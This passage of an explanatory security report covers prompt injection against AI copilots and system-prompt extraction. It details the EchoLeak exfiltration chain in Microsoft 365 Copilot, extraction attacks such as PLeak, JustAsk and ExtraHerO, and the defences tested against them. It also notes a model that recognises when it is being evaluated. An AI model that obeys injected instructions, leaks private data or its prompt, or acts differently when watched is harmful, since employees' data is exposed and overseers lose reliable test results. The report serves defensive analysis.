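Success rates also depend heavily on what the assistant is doing. In Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted programming environment, even without additional safeguards. When the same model used a computer's graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Allowing 200 attempts raised the success rate to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

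Later models resisted injection better on several tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that in the company's internal tests of indirect injection, the average success rate per attempt fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. Gray Swan also tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, using 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's competitions earlier in the year. The scenarios covered programming, computer use and other tools. Within 15 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

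The 0.21% and 8.5% figures for GPT-6 Astra measure different things. OpenAI's internal figure of 0.21% is the average success rate across individual attempts by its own attacker, while Gray Swan's 8.5% is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts with attacks that people had devised. Gray Swan chose those attacks before GPT-6 Astra came out, so the test does not show how the model would fare against attacks designed specifically for it.

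Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's review of Anthropic's figures, reports a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in programming tasks, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the rate per attempt, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, attackers succeeded in fewer than one scenario in 200. A company comparing products would need to know which rate was reported.

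Comparisons within one test are more informative. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of Anthropic's spring 2026 results, covers a benchmark that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute. The summary gives a success rate of up to 75.6% within a hundred attempts for the Gemini models then available from Google, and figures from near zero to 4.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection.

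Both companies have since released newer models, and progress on one release does not guarantee progress on the next. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as reporting "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in both GPT-6.2 models. Jailbreaking is a different attack from prompt injection, but developers use similar training against both. OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises when it is being evaluated. If a model behaves more carefully in tests than in real use, low injection success rates in tests are weaker evidence that it will resist attacks at work.

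### Whether a low rate is low enough

OpenAI argues for continued training because these results are improving. Suppose a company's copilot reads 10,000 hostile emails in a year and OpenAI's average rates apply. GPT-5.6 Sol would follow about 377 of the injections and GPT-6 Astra about 21. OpenAI expects to lower the rate further by training against stronger attackers and using more computing power. It also combines training with human testing, other safeguards and live monitoring, so an injection that gets past the model may still fail. On this view, prompt injection becomes a risk to manage, much as email providers manage spam.

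Critics reply that an attacker may need only one success. Narisetty and colleagues argue that a defence whose failure rate keeps rising with repeated attempts "reduces incidents; it does not bound them." They quote OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'." The inseparability theorem gives a theoretical reason to expect that defences inside the model cannot guarantee protection. Designs such as CaMeL and Progent instead enforce limits in software outside the model.

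The two sides agree on most of the facts, and which is right for a given company depends on the attacker and on what the copilot can access. An attacker who sends the same crude injection to thousands of companies will mostly fail against a recent model, and each improvement in training prevents real losses. A company that an attacker targets specifically is at greater risk. One successful email could make the copilot leak the salary sheet, and the company could not get it back.

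Such an attacker can often practise elsewhere before trying the company's own copilot, which reduces the risk that repeated failures will give them away. OpenAI demonstrated this with an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red first refined its attacks on a simulation that closely resembled the real agent. It then achieved all three of its goals on the live machine, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

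## Why separating each user's data does not stop an injection

If some injections will always succeed, the damage depends on what a hijacked copilot can reach. Companies limit this with per-user data segregation, which lets the copilot retrieve only what the current user may read. This stops strangers and most colleagues from getting a salary spreadsheet through the copilot. But it does not stop an injection from making the copilot leak the spreadsheet while answering someone who is allowed to read it.

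### How a copilot keeps users' data apart

Microsoft 365 Copilot separates data between companies and between people in the same company. Each customer has a tenant, its own part of the service with its own accounts, mail and files. Microsoft isolates tenants through the system that handles sign-in and access rights. Even if the stranger's employer also pays for Copilot, the stranger cannot use it to search the data of the employee's company.

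Inside a company, Copilot searches under the identity of the person asking, and Microsoft describes the search as "security trimmed" to that person's permissions. Microsoft (2026) published a design for developers of similar assistants. In that design, a program stores each document in a search index along with its access list, which names the people and groups who may open it. When a user asks a question, the software filters the results by the stored permissions.

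This filter is ordinary software, so an attacker cannot defeat it by rewording an email, a method that works against classifiers and trained models. If the employee has no access to the chief executive's mailbox, no injection can make retrieval return messages from it. This protection depends on the search running under her identity, and would be lost if the agent had organisation-wide access.

Permission trimming has two benefits. A stranger cannot question the copilot directly, because it answers only users who have signed in under their company's usual rules, including multifactor authentication. An attacker who hijacks an employee's session also gets no more than that employee could read. As Microsoft argues, this helps contain the damage. A canteen worker's hijacked session, for example, should expose far less than a finance employee's.

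### What a leak requires

An injection can steal data only if three conditions hold together:

- Text written by the attacker enters the user's context window.
- The same window holds something the attacker may not read.
- The attacker can observe some effect of the output.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can easily trick an assistant into handing over data if the assistant is exposed to untrusted content, has access to private data, and can communicate externally. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta.

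An attacker may need to observe only a very small effect to steal data. Microsoft (2025) lists pictures, links and tools that can write to a public code repository among the ways to send data out, but also describes a case in which the attacker can see only whether the assistant has used a particular tool. An injection could then leak data one bit at a time by controlling whether the assistant uses that tool.

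Per-user segregation rules out none of these conditions. Let $D$ be the set of items that retrieval puts in the context window, $R(e)$ the set of items the employee may read and $R(a)$ the set the attacker may read. Permission trimming guarantees that

$$D\subseteq R(e)$$

that is, everything retrieved is something the employee may read. The data at risk is

$$D\setminus R(a)$$

which is everything retrieved that the attacker may not read. The guarantee doesn't involve $R(a)$ at all, because the software checks the rights of the person asking and the attacker never asks.

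In the leave example, $D$ contains the leave policy, the stranger's email and the salary sheet. The stranger is allowed to read only the email, so the policy and the sheet are both at risk. The attacker could also be a colleague who shares a document containing hidden instructions with the employee. The colleague can already read the policy, so only the salary sheet is at risk. Permissions inside a company exist mainly to keep colleagues out of each other's files, and an injection can expose those files even when the permissions are enforced correctly.

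### Where every check passes

Suppose that the stranger's email contains an injection telling the model to put the salary figures into the web address of a picture. The software then makes these checks:

| Step | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger sends the email | May outsiders write to this employee? | Yes |
| The employee asks about leave | Has she signed in, and may she use the copilot? | Yes |
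| Retrieval selects the leave policy | May she read it? | Yes, like all staff |
| Retrieval selects the stranger's email | May she read it? | Yes, she received it |
| Retrieval selects the salary sheet | May she read it? | Yes, with a few colleagues |
| The copilot shows her an answer that includes the picture | May she see the salary figures? | Yes |
| Her browser requests the picture from the stranger's server | No check on who may read the data | The figures leave the company |

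A web address can carry information as well as a location, and a server normally logs the addresses that browsers request from it, so the stranger only has to read that log to get the information. An access log at the company would show the employee's account opening files she is allowed to open.

To stop the attack before its last step, a stricter permission check would have to refuse the employee something she is entitled to. A check on the last step could block the leak, but it would have to control where the data goes, and an access list records only who may read it.

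### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew this pattern long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, in a system directory. The compiler collected statistics on how people used the programming language and saved them to a file in the same directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to files there.

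The directory also held the company's billing records. Anyone running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. That user had no right to change it, but the operating system checked the compiler's rights, which covered the whole directory, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources, its own licence to write to the directory and the authority of whoever ran it, and could not keep them apart. He considered having the compiler refuse certain file names, but some users had legitimate reasons to write to that directory, and the list of sensitive files would keep changing. Tymshare's engineers added a way for the compiler to choose which authority to use, but some applications soon needed more than two.

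Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and someone with no right to the billing records would have no capability for them. Hardy left it as an exercise for readers to show that access lists do not solve the problem. They fail in the Tymshare case because the operating system checks the list for the program making the request, and the compiler was allowed to write to the billing records.

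A copilot is in a similar position. It has the employee's authority and takes in text from a stranger who has none, and retrieval checks only the employee's rights. But capabilities would help less here. The compiler wrote statistics in one step and debugging output in another, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. A language model writes one answer from everything in its context window, with no separate step for acting on the stranger's behalf, and the employee did authorise it to read the salary sheet.

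David C draws the same distinction. In his view engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, while a language model is "inherently confusable". He recommends an idea from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. In the notation above, every author $a$ of an item in $D$ would add a condition, and the system would have to ensure that

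$$D\subseteq R(e)\cap R(a)$$

This would prevent the leak. The stranger is not allowed to read the policy or the salary sheet, so the copilot could not have either in its context window with the stranger's email. But it would also stop the copilot from checking the stranger's question against the leave policy, which the employee might reasonably want it to do. Information-flow labels, which software outside the model enforces, are a more flexible version of the same idea.

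The missing protection is integrity, which here means that untrusted input cannot steer a trusted operation. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave the first formal definition of a program free of confused deputy attacks and related it to integrity. Permission trimming controls which items the copilot reads for the employee, but not whose text steers how the copilot uses them.

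### EchoLeak

In 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security demonstrated such a leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot and named the vulnerability EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public material, describes an attacker who could email an employee but had no account at the company and could not query Copilot. The victim only had to use Copilot for ordinary work.

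Ravia, who described the attack for the company's research team, Aim Labs, names four safeguards that it bypassed, including Microsoft's injection classifier. The researchers worded the email as if its instructions were for the human recipient and never mentioned Copilot or AI, and the classifier missed it. Ravia partly blames a shortage of good training examples, because an injection can be written on any topic and in any tone or language. The email also covered several common office subjects, such as leave of absence, to make Copilot more likely to retrieve it.

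The email instructed the model to find the most sensitive information in its context window and put it into a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot's software normally removed links to outside sites before the user could click them. But models format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation with more than one way to write a link, and the software did not recognise a less common form. The researchers could already steal data this way if the victim clicked the link.

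They then removed the need for a click by having the model put an image in its answer, since a browser fetches images automatically when it displays the answer. Copilot's software also missed the less common notation for images. But the browser enforced a content security policy, which lists the sources from which a page may load content. The attacker's server was not on Microsoft's list for images, so the browser blocked the request.

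Microsoft's list included many of its own services, and some of them fetched material from other sites on a user's behalf. The researchers first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files and sites, but the victim would have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a Microsoft Teams service that didn't require this. The browser asked Teams for the picture, which the policy allowed, and Teams passed the request on to the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address.

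The remaining safeguard was that Copilot normally cites its sources, which could have alerted the victim to the strange email. But the email included an instruction telling its recipient never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not cite it in the answer.

None of these four failures involved a breakdown in permissions. Goldman (2025) writes in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that the attack bypassed protections that ensure users can reach only their own files, but the steps Ravia describes did not require bypassing them. Copilot retrieved the data for the victim, who was entitled to it, and the attack only had to influence what happened next.

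### Dates, severity and damage

Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that the team spent about three months figuring out how Copilot worked. It discovered the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the final repair, which Microsoft made on its own servers, to May. Microsoft and Aim disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Gruss considered five months a long time for such a repair and said Microsoft had needed time to involve the right teams and explain a new kind of vulnerability to them.

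GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists two severity scores out of 10 for the flaw, 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from NIST. Both organizations rated it an easy attack that needs no account and no action by the victim and can expose highly confidential data. Microsoft also judged that the harm extended beyond the vulnerable component and slightly affected data integrity, while NIST judged that it did neither. Either view of how far the harm extended is defensible for a leak of this kind, since the victim was entitled to read everything that left the company.

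Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected any customers and that customers did not need to do anything. Aim knew of no victims either, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation on 14 June. Microsoft runs the service, so outsiders can do little to check its statement, but nothing in the public record contradicts it. EchoLeak is good evidence that the attack worked against a widely used product with several safeguards, but it does not show how often criminals attempt such attacks.

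Ravia writes that the attack could leak anything in the context window, including the whole chat history and any files Copilot had retrieved, while Microsoft's *AI Application Security Series 1* describes the possible loss as "limited data to which the victim already has access". Both descriptions can be true because the victim's permissions limited what could enter the window. For the employee in the example, that limited data would include the salary sheet.

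### Whether the attack needs a new name

Ravia calls the central step of EchoLeak an LLM scope violation, in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data in its context window without the user's explicit consent. He compares it to a standard Unix feature that lets a program run with its owner's rights instead of those of the person who started it. An attacker with few rights can misuse such a program to reach protected files, much as the Tymshare user misused the compiler.

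Ravia thinks a more precise term would help engineers build more precise defences. He cites the precedent of the stack overflow, a type of memory error. Once engineers had distinguished it from other buffer overflows, they could develop a specific protection against it. He thinks the clearest warning sign in EchoLeak is that an email refers to information outside itself, and Aim built a product to detect such violations.

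Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, replied that the pattern was not new and did not need its own term. He argued that any prompt injection is possible because models have never been able to take account of where a token came from. He is right about the cause, but Ravia's term, "scope violation", is narrower than prompt injection. If an email makes the copilot misstate the leave policy, that is an injection but not a scope violation, because the email has not made the copilot draw on any other data.

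The term is less useful for detecting hostile emails. The stranger's harmless question about unused leave also refers to information outside the email, so a detector would still have to determine what the employee wants to share.

The confused deputy is the broadest of the three ideas. It covers any misuse of borrowed authority, including the Tymshare case, in which the company lost data but nobody stole it. A scope violation is a confused deputy problem inside a context window. The lethal trifecta describes an assistant in which a scope violation can lead to data theft. If the assistant had no way to send data out, the stranger's email could still distort the employee's answer, but the salary figures would stay in her chat.

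Developers usually respond by blocking that outward route. Willison lists 14 earlier cases, reported between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from companies including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Slack. Almost all the developers fixed them promptly, mostly in this way. The fix stops the reported attack but leaves untrusted text and private data together in the context window, where another attacker can look for another way to send the data out.

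Microsoft has since announced and fixed other Copilot flaws that could expose data, including *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. Microsoft describes *CVE-2026-42824* in terms close to those used for EchoLeak, as a command injection that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information. The attacks may have worked differently, but the similar descriptions suggest that fixing EchoLeak did not end this class of flaw.

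### Whether tighter permissions would be enough

Some administrators and vendors say the real problem is excessive access. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* argues that Copilot "does not bypass security; it reflects it", and that companies have let too many people open too many files. Microsoft gives the example of someone who changes departments but keeps access to the old department's data. Few people would search through files they had forgotten they could open, but a copilot may retrieve those files whenever they resemble the user's question.

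Oversharing makes an injection more damaging in two ways. It increases the amount that one hijacked session can expose, and it increases the number of sessions through which an attacker can reach a particular file. Suppose that someone has shared the salary sheet with all 500 employees by mistake. An attacker emails each of them, with a 1% chance each time that their copilot leaks the sheet. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be

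$$1-0.99^{500}\approx 99.3\%$$

If only five people could open the sheet, the chance would be

$$1-0.99^{5}\approx 4.9\%$$

Real attempts are not independent, because the employees use the same copilot with the same filters. An email that fails against one employee will often fail against the rest, so the true difference is probably smaller. Correcting the permissions is still worthwhile, and Microsoft offers administrators tools to find overshared files, restrict access to sites and remove old data.

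A company can also give the copilot fewer rights than its user. It can put a sensitivity label on the salary sheet and, as Microsoft explains, set a policy that stops Copilot from summarising files with that label, even for people who may open them. Ravia writes that, as far as his team knew, no administrator's setting could have prevented EchoLeak. That may be true of the attack as a whole, but a policy that kept the sheet out of Copilot should also have stopped the attack from leaking it. The finance staff would lose Copilot's help with salaries, though, and the company would have to label every sensitive file correctly.

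Neither measure solves the problem of the employee's own mailbox. Even if the company's permissions are perfect and only she can open her mail, her mailbox contains both private data, such as a letter about her health or a contract under negotiation, and whatever strangers have sent her. It therefore supplies both the attacker's text and the data worth stealing. The company cannot tighten her access, because she needs to read her own mail.

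An organisation could exclude a user's mailbox from the copilot, but the user would lose one of the main reasons for having a copilot. Microsoft advises organisations to trust AI only with information they "could afford to expose", and most people have work emails that don't meet that standard.

Microsoft advises developers to design systems assuming that some attacks will succeed, and to combine several defences. Besides using permissions, it blocks known routes for sending data out and requires the user's approval for some actions. In Outlook, for instance, Copilot can draft a message but the user has to send it. Such approval would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the data left when the browser loaded a picture, which needs no approval.

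## How attackers recover hidden system prompts

Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot behaved. An attacker who extracts the system prompt can learn some of the same information, such as which tools the model can call and which requests it should refuse.

The stranger in the leave example cannot query the employee's copilot. But if the developer sells the same product to other companies, the stranger can subscribe to it and query that copy. The stranger can then learn whatever the two system prompts have in common without sending the employee anything.

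### Why the text can leak

A model has to read its system prompt to follow it, so the prompt must be in the context window. Models routinely copy text from the window into their answers, for instance when they quote a policy. Nothing marks the system prompt as text that the model may use but cannot repeat, so it stays secret only if the model declines to repeat it.

Developers also train models to be helpful, which works against secrecy. *PSM* (Jawad and Brunel, 2025) points out that a model treats an extraction request as just another instruction. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups extraction methods by the weakness they exploit. Persuasive methods pit the model's helpfulness against its instructions to keep the prompt secret. Structural methods put the request in an unusual form that the model never learned to refuse.

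In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that as a model began its answer, its attention moved away from the instruction to keep the prompt secret and towards the attacker's request. They call this attention drift. A model calculates attention weights by exponentiating scores, which magnifies small differences. Between two tokens, one that scores a point higher gets 73% of the attention, and one that scores two points higher gets 88%.

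The researchers also measured how often prompts leak in practice. They sent extraction requests collected from public security projects to 200 apps on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Quora's Poe. Of the 1,200 apps, 1,064 leaked their system prompts, with rates from 81% to 93.5% across platforms. When the developer did not confirm a leak, the researchers accepted it if at least seven of ten repeated requests gave consistent text and two reviewers agreed.

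About 52% of the developers whose prompts leaked had told the model not to reveal them. Such instructions often fail, but measuring how much they help would also require the share for apps that did not leak. Every leaked prompt disclosed how the app worked, 5.1% disclosed details of its tools and workflows, and another 1.6% exposed access secrets. For example, the developer of one popular travel-planning app had put the key to a map service in the system prompt, where anyone who extracted the prompt could use it.

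### The main methods

The simplest method is to ask the model for its prompt, and early models had little resistance to this. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tried simple requests on seven open models and recovered 42.5% to 74.1% of prompts exactly, and 67.9% to 94.5% approximately.

An attacker can also spread the request over a conversation, starting with a harmless question about the assistant's role and asking for slightly more each time. The survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which using several turns raised the average success rate from 17.7% to 86.2%. It also links leakage to sycophancy, models' tendency to go along with the user.

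Attackers can also ask for the prompt in a different format. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) wrote system prompts containing confidential details and kept 46 that the models did not reveal when asked directly. They then asked seven models to present the same instructions in various formats. On average, 77% of attempts using one common configuration-file format disclosed at least part of the protected content, compared with 11% for Morse code. The models apparently treated the configuration-file request as routine formatting. Disguising the letters was much less effective, partly because some models handle such codes poorly.

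The models in that test were mostly small or several generations old, but the weakness persists in real products. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a customer-support assistant that refused every direct question about itself and never revealed its system prompt. But when asked for a different output format, it disclosed internal data, including its tool calls.

Attackers can also have a program search for an effective request. Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLeak*, did this without access to the target's internals. They built practice apps from an open model and a collection of known system prompts, and searched for a request that made the practice apps repeat their prompts. They then sent that request to the real target. For a request $q$ and a set $D$ of practice prompts, the search minimises

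$$L(q)=-\sum_{s\in D}\frac{1}{n_s}\log \Pr(s\mid s,q)$$

where $\Pr(s\mid s,q)$ is the probability that the model, given the prompt $s$ followed by the request, answers with exactly $s$, and $n_s$ is the number of tokens in $s$. Exact copying is a demanding goal. A model that copies each token correctly with probability 0.99 reproduces a 500-token prompt perfectly less than 1% of the time, while at 0.999 it does so about 61% of the time.

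PLeak's search starts with only the first few tokens of each practice prompt and gradually extends the target. The opening matters most because a model that has begun to recite a text tends to continue. PLeak also sends several different requests to the real app and keeps what the answers have in common. In a test on 50 Poe apps, it recovered 68% of the prompts exactly, while handwritten requests from earlier research recovered 20%.

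The last method infers the prompt from a model's ordinary answers, without asking about the prompt. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024) describes this technique, called output2prompt. It uses a second model, trained to take several answers to the same prompt and generate the prompt likely to have produced them. The answers differ in wording but have similar content, which carries information about the prompt. A filter that looks for suspicious requests has little to detect, but the result is a reconstruction and can miss anything that did not affect the answers.

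### An agent that chooses among strategies

Zheng and colleagues automated the choice of method. Their system, JustAsk, is an AI agent with 28 strategies written by the researchers, half of them single requests and half multi-turn conversations. The agent does not invent strategies, but it learns which ones work on a given target. Before each attempt, it calculates a score for every strategy $s$:

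$$\text{UCB}(s)=\bar r_s+\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_s}}$$

Here $\bar r_s$ is the strategy's average success so far, $N$ is the total number of attempts and $n_s$ is the number that used this strategy. The agent picks the strategy with the highest score, and the second term gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. Suppose that after ten attempts, one strategy has an average of 0.75 from eight tries and another has 0.5 from two. Their scores are about 1.51 and 2.02, so the agent tries the second again, despite its lower average, because two attempts are too few to judge it by. Statisticians call this a bandit rule, after the problem of choosing between slot machines with unknown odds.

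In January 2026, researchers ran JustAsk on 41 commercial models, with up to 20 attempts on each, and counted all 41 as successes. A single request was enough for 33 models, while the other eight required a conversation. GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI programming model, took an 11-turn sequence.

The researchers had no true prompts to compare most of these results with, so they judged success by consistency. They converted the extracted texts into embeddings and measured how similar the texts were across repeated attempts with one strategy, and across attempts with different strategies. They averaged the two measurements into a consistency score and counted a score of at least 0.7 as success.

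Agreement of this kind is weaker evidence than a match with the true prompt, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. In JustAsk's results, 11 of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one, whatever strategy the agent used. JustAsk also classed 68% of the extracted texts as weak, meaning they contained little beyond the model's identity and general guidelines about being helpful and harmless. Only one model, xAI's Grok, returned its actual prompt text.

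It is also unclear how much hidden text some of these models had. Zheng and colleagues reached them through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many developers' APIs. Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts* says that updates to the prompts in its Claude apps do not apply to its API, so a Claude model reached this way could have been describing habits it learned in training rather than a hidden prompt. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), xAI does add text to Grok requests sent through its API. This may be why JustAsk recovered Grok's prompt so fully.

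The evidence is better where the researchers could check an extracted prompt against another version. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, disclosed its own instructions after a simple request. Its subagents, helper models that handle parts of a task, refused at first but disclosed theirs after Claude Code persuaded them. Other people had already recovered the prompts by taking apart the published software. For the subagent that explores a user's files, the two versions had a similarity of 0.94. The wording differed, but both banned creating, changing or deleting files. Grok's extracted prompt had a similarity of 0.89 to the version that xAI publishes.

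In tests with known prompts, consistency also correlated with similarity to the real prompt (0.94). This supports using consistency as a guide when a hidden prompt exists, but not when there is little to find and the model invents the same text each time.

The bandit rule itself made a modest difference. Against Claude Sonnet 4 with a known prompt, plain requests reached a similarity of 0.80 within three attempts, slightly higher than JustAsk's 0.76. By ten attempts, JustAsk had reached 0.89, while plain requests had not improved.

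### Longer prompts and hidden steps

A copilot's prompt is usually longer and more structured than those of the small apps on Poe, and its user sees only part of what the model produces. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, tested what these differences do to extraction. They assembled 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity:

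| Level | Typical length | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 tokens | A persona |
| 2 | 250 tokens | A persona, with either format rules or tools |
| 3 | 500 tokens | A persona, format rules, tools and multi-step logic |
| 4 | 600 tokens | The same, with defences such as reminders and decoy prompts |
| 5 | 4,000 tokens or more | Prompts from real services, which may combine all of these |

A standard attack based on direct requests recovered less as the level rose. It also did worse when software returned only the model's final answer, without its reasoning and tool calls, because the attacker had less output to work from. A reply long enough to cover a 100-token persona may cover only a fragment of a 4,000-token prompt.

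Li and colleagues designed an attack called ExtraHerO for these conditions. It starts with a template of the sections such prompts usually have and recovers them one at a time, using the sections already recovered as context for the rest. After each reply, one language model identifies what is still missing and a second model writes the next question. The attack stops when replies add nothing new, and restarts with a different approach when the replies seem to be made up.

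Li and colleagues also questioned the usual ways of scoring an extraction. Suppose the true prompt instructs an agent to read the user's calendar and summarise upcoming events, and the extracted version instructs it to refuse to do so. A common measure of word overlap gives the extracted version 84 out of 100, although its meaning is reversed. The researchers therefore also counted how many of a prompt's key terms, such as its role, concepts and constraints, appeared in the extracted version.

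On a chatbot running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, ExtraHerO recovered an average of 30.9% of the key terms, compared with 20.0% for the best older attack and 0.3% for Output2prompt. ExtraHerO scored much higher on similarity in overall meaning, at 75%. An attacker therefore tends to get a good general account of a long prompt but miss most of its specifics.

The researchers also attacked six agents that operate phones, browsers and computers. They displayed the requests as text on a web page, where the agent read them and typed its answer. ExtraHerO recovered between 4% and 77% of the key terms across the agents, while most of the older attacks recovered none from most of the agents. The attacker only needs to control a page that the agent visits and doesn't have to be the agent's user.

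### What the prompt is worth to an attacker

Li and colleagues measured the value of an extracted prompt by what it adds to a later attack. They call this adversarial utility:

$$U=\text{ASR}_{\text{with}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{without}}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate with and without the extracted prompt. The later attack was an injection that tried to make the chatbot print a set phrase. It succeeded 13.33% of the time without the prompt and 76.67% with the one ExtraHerO had recovered, so the adversarial utility was about 63 percentage points. Prompts from the other extraction methods raised the success rate to between 40.67% and 70.67%.

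These figures probably overstate how much knowing the prompt helped, because the wording of the injection changed too. Without the extracted prompt, the injection bluntly told the model to disregard its instructions. With the prompt, it asked for the phrase as an acknowledgement of the text that followed. The output2prompt reconstructions contained almost none of the key terms and still raised the success rate by 27 points, which suggests that the wording accounts for a good part of the effect. A fairer comparison would use the new wording with an unrelated prompt attached. Printing a harmless phrase is also easier than stealing a file, and recent models resist injections much better than GPT-4o does.

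Still, knowing the system prompt plausibly helps an attacker. Someone who knows how a copilot's developer words its instructions can write an email in the same style, and models partly infer the source of a text from its style. Knowing the tools' names and the grounds for refusal also reduces guesswork. Yang and colleagues cite a vulnerability in Windsurf, a programming assistant, in which attackers could use leaked prompt logic to misuse a poorly protected URL-reading tool and steal configuration files.

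### Defences against extraction

The usual defence is a sentence in the system prompt telling the model not to reveal it. Zheng and colleagues tested this on four leading models of early 2026, using known prompts. The sentence reduced the average similarity between the extracted and true prompts by 6.0%, from 0.719 to 0.676, though similarity rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5. A longer instruction that described known attack strategies and how to respond to them reduced the average by 18.4%, to 0.587, and no model's score fell below 0.5.

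Similarity in meaning may understate how much a secrecy instruction helps, because even a vague description of a prompt scores fairly high. When Li and colleagues added such an instruction, the similarity of ExtraHerO's results fell only from 81% to 73%, but the share of key terms recovered fell from 50% to 15%. The instruction did little to hide what the assistant was for, but it protected many of the details. The researchers had not adapted ExtraHerO to the defence, and an attacker who did might recover more.

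Developers can also have a program rewrite the prompt. Jawad and Brunel's method, PSM, adds a short protective text to the end. One language model proposes five versions, the program tests each against 50 extraction requests and a set of ordinary questions, and the model uses the best results to write the next five. The program heavily penalises any version that makes the ordinary answers noticeably worse. Jawad and Brunel compared the result with simpler defences on GPT-4.1 mini, using attacks that had played no part in the search:

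| Defence | Ordinary extraction requests | Same requests, asking for another language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 59% |
| Instruction not to reveal the prompt | 51% | not reported |
| Decoy prompt | 41% | not reported |
| Filter that blocks any five consecutive words of the prompt | 3% | 48% |
| PSM | 5% | 6% |

Each percentage is the share of attempts in which a judging model found that the answer conveyed the prompt's full meaning. The output filter worked very well until the attacker asked for a translation, which has no five words in common with the original. PLeak gets around such filters similarly, by asking for a transformed version of the prompt that the attacker can change back. PSM withstood both tests with almost no loss of ordinary performance. However, Jawad and Brunel did not test it in multi-turn conversations, and they warn that it may not transfer to new kinds of attack.

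Rewriting the system prompt also helps against attacks that request it in a different format. Sahu and colleagues had a reasoning model turn loose confidentiality statements into explicit rules, including one that secrecy overrides any request about format. When attackers asked for the prompt as a configuration file, their average success rate across the seven models fell from 77% to 30%. The benefit varied by model, with the rate falling from 63% to 7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but only from 87% to 61% for the small open model Llama 3 8B.

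Other defences don't rely on the prompt's wording. Nayan and colleagues built AdvGuard, a detector that examines a user's whole series of questions, because an attacker can split an extraction into requests that each seem harmless. It links each question to the most similar earlier one, and a classifier judges whether the resulting pattern looks like an extraction. Against PLeak and another automated attack, it kept the rate of exact leaks at or below 1%, while wrongly flagging at most 3.4% of harmless traffic. AdvGuard cannot connect questions sent from separate accounts, and it does not check requests hidden in a document or web page that the assistant reads.

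Yang and colleagues compared seven earlier defences and found that those that changed only the wording left the app useful but leaked, while stronger ones made its answers worse. Their own defence, AREA, places a learned set of numbers after the secrecy instruction to pull the model's attention back to it. AREA protected prompts about as well as the strongest existing methods, and the apps scored on average 33% higher for usability. This supports their view that leaks happen partly because the model's attention drifts away from the instruction. Only a company that runs the model itself can use AREA, because the numbers bypass the ordinary text input.

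### Whether the prompt should be a secret

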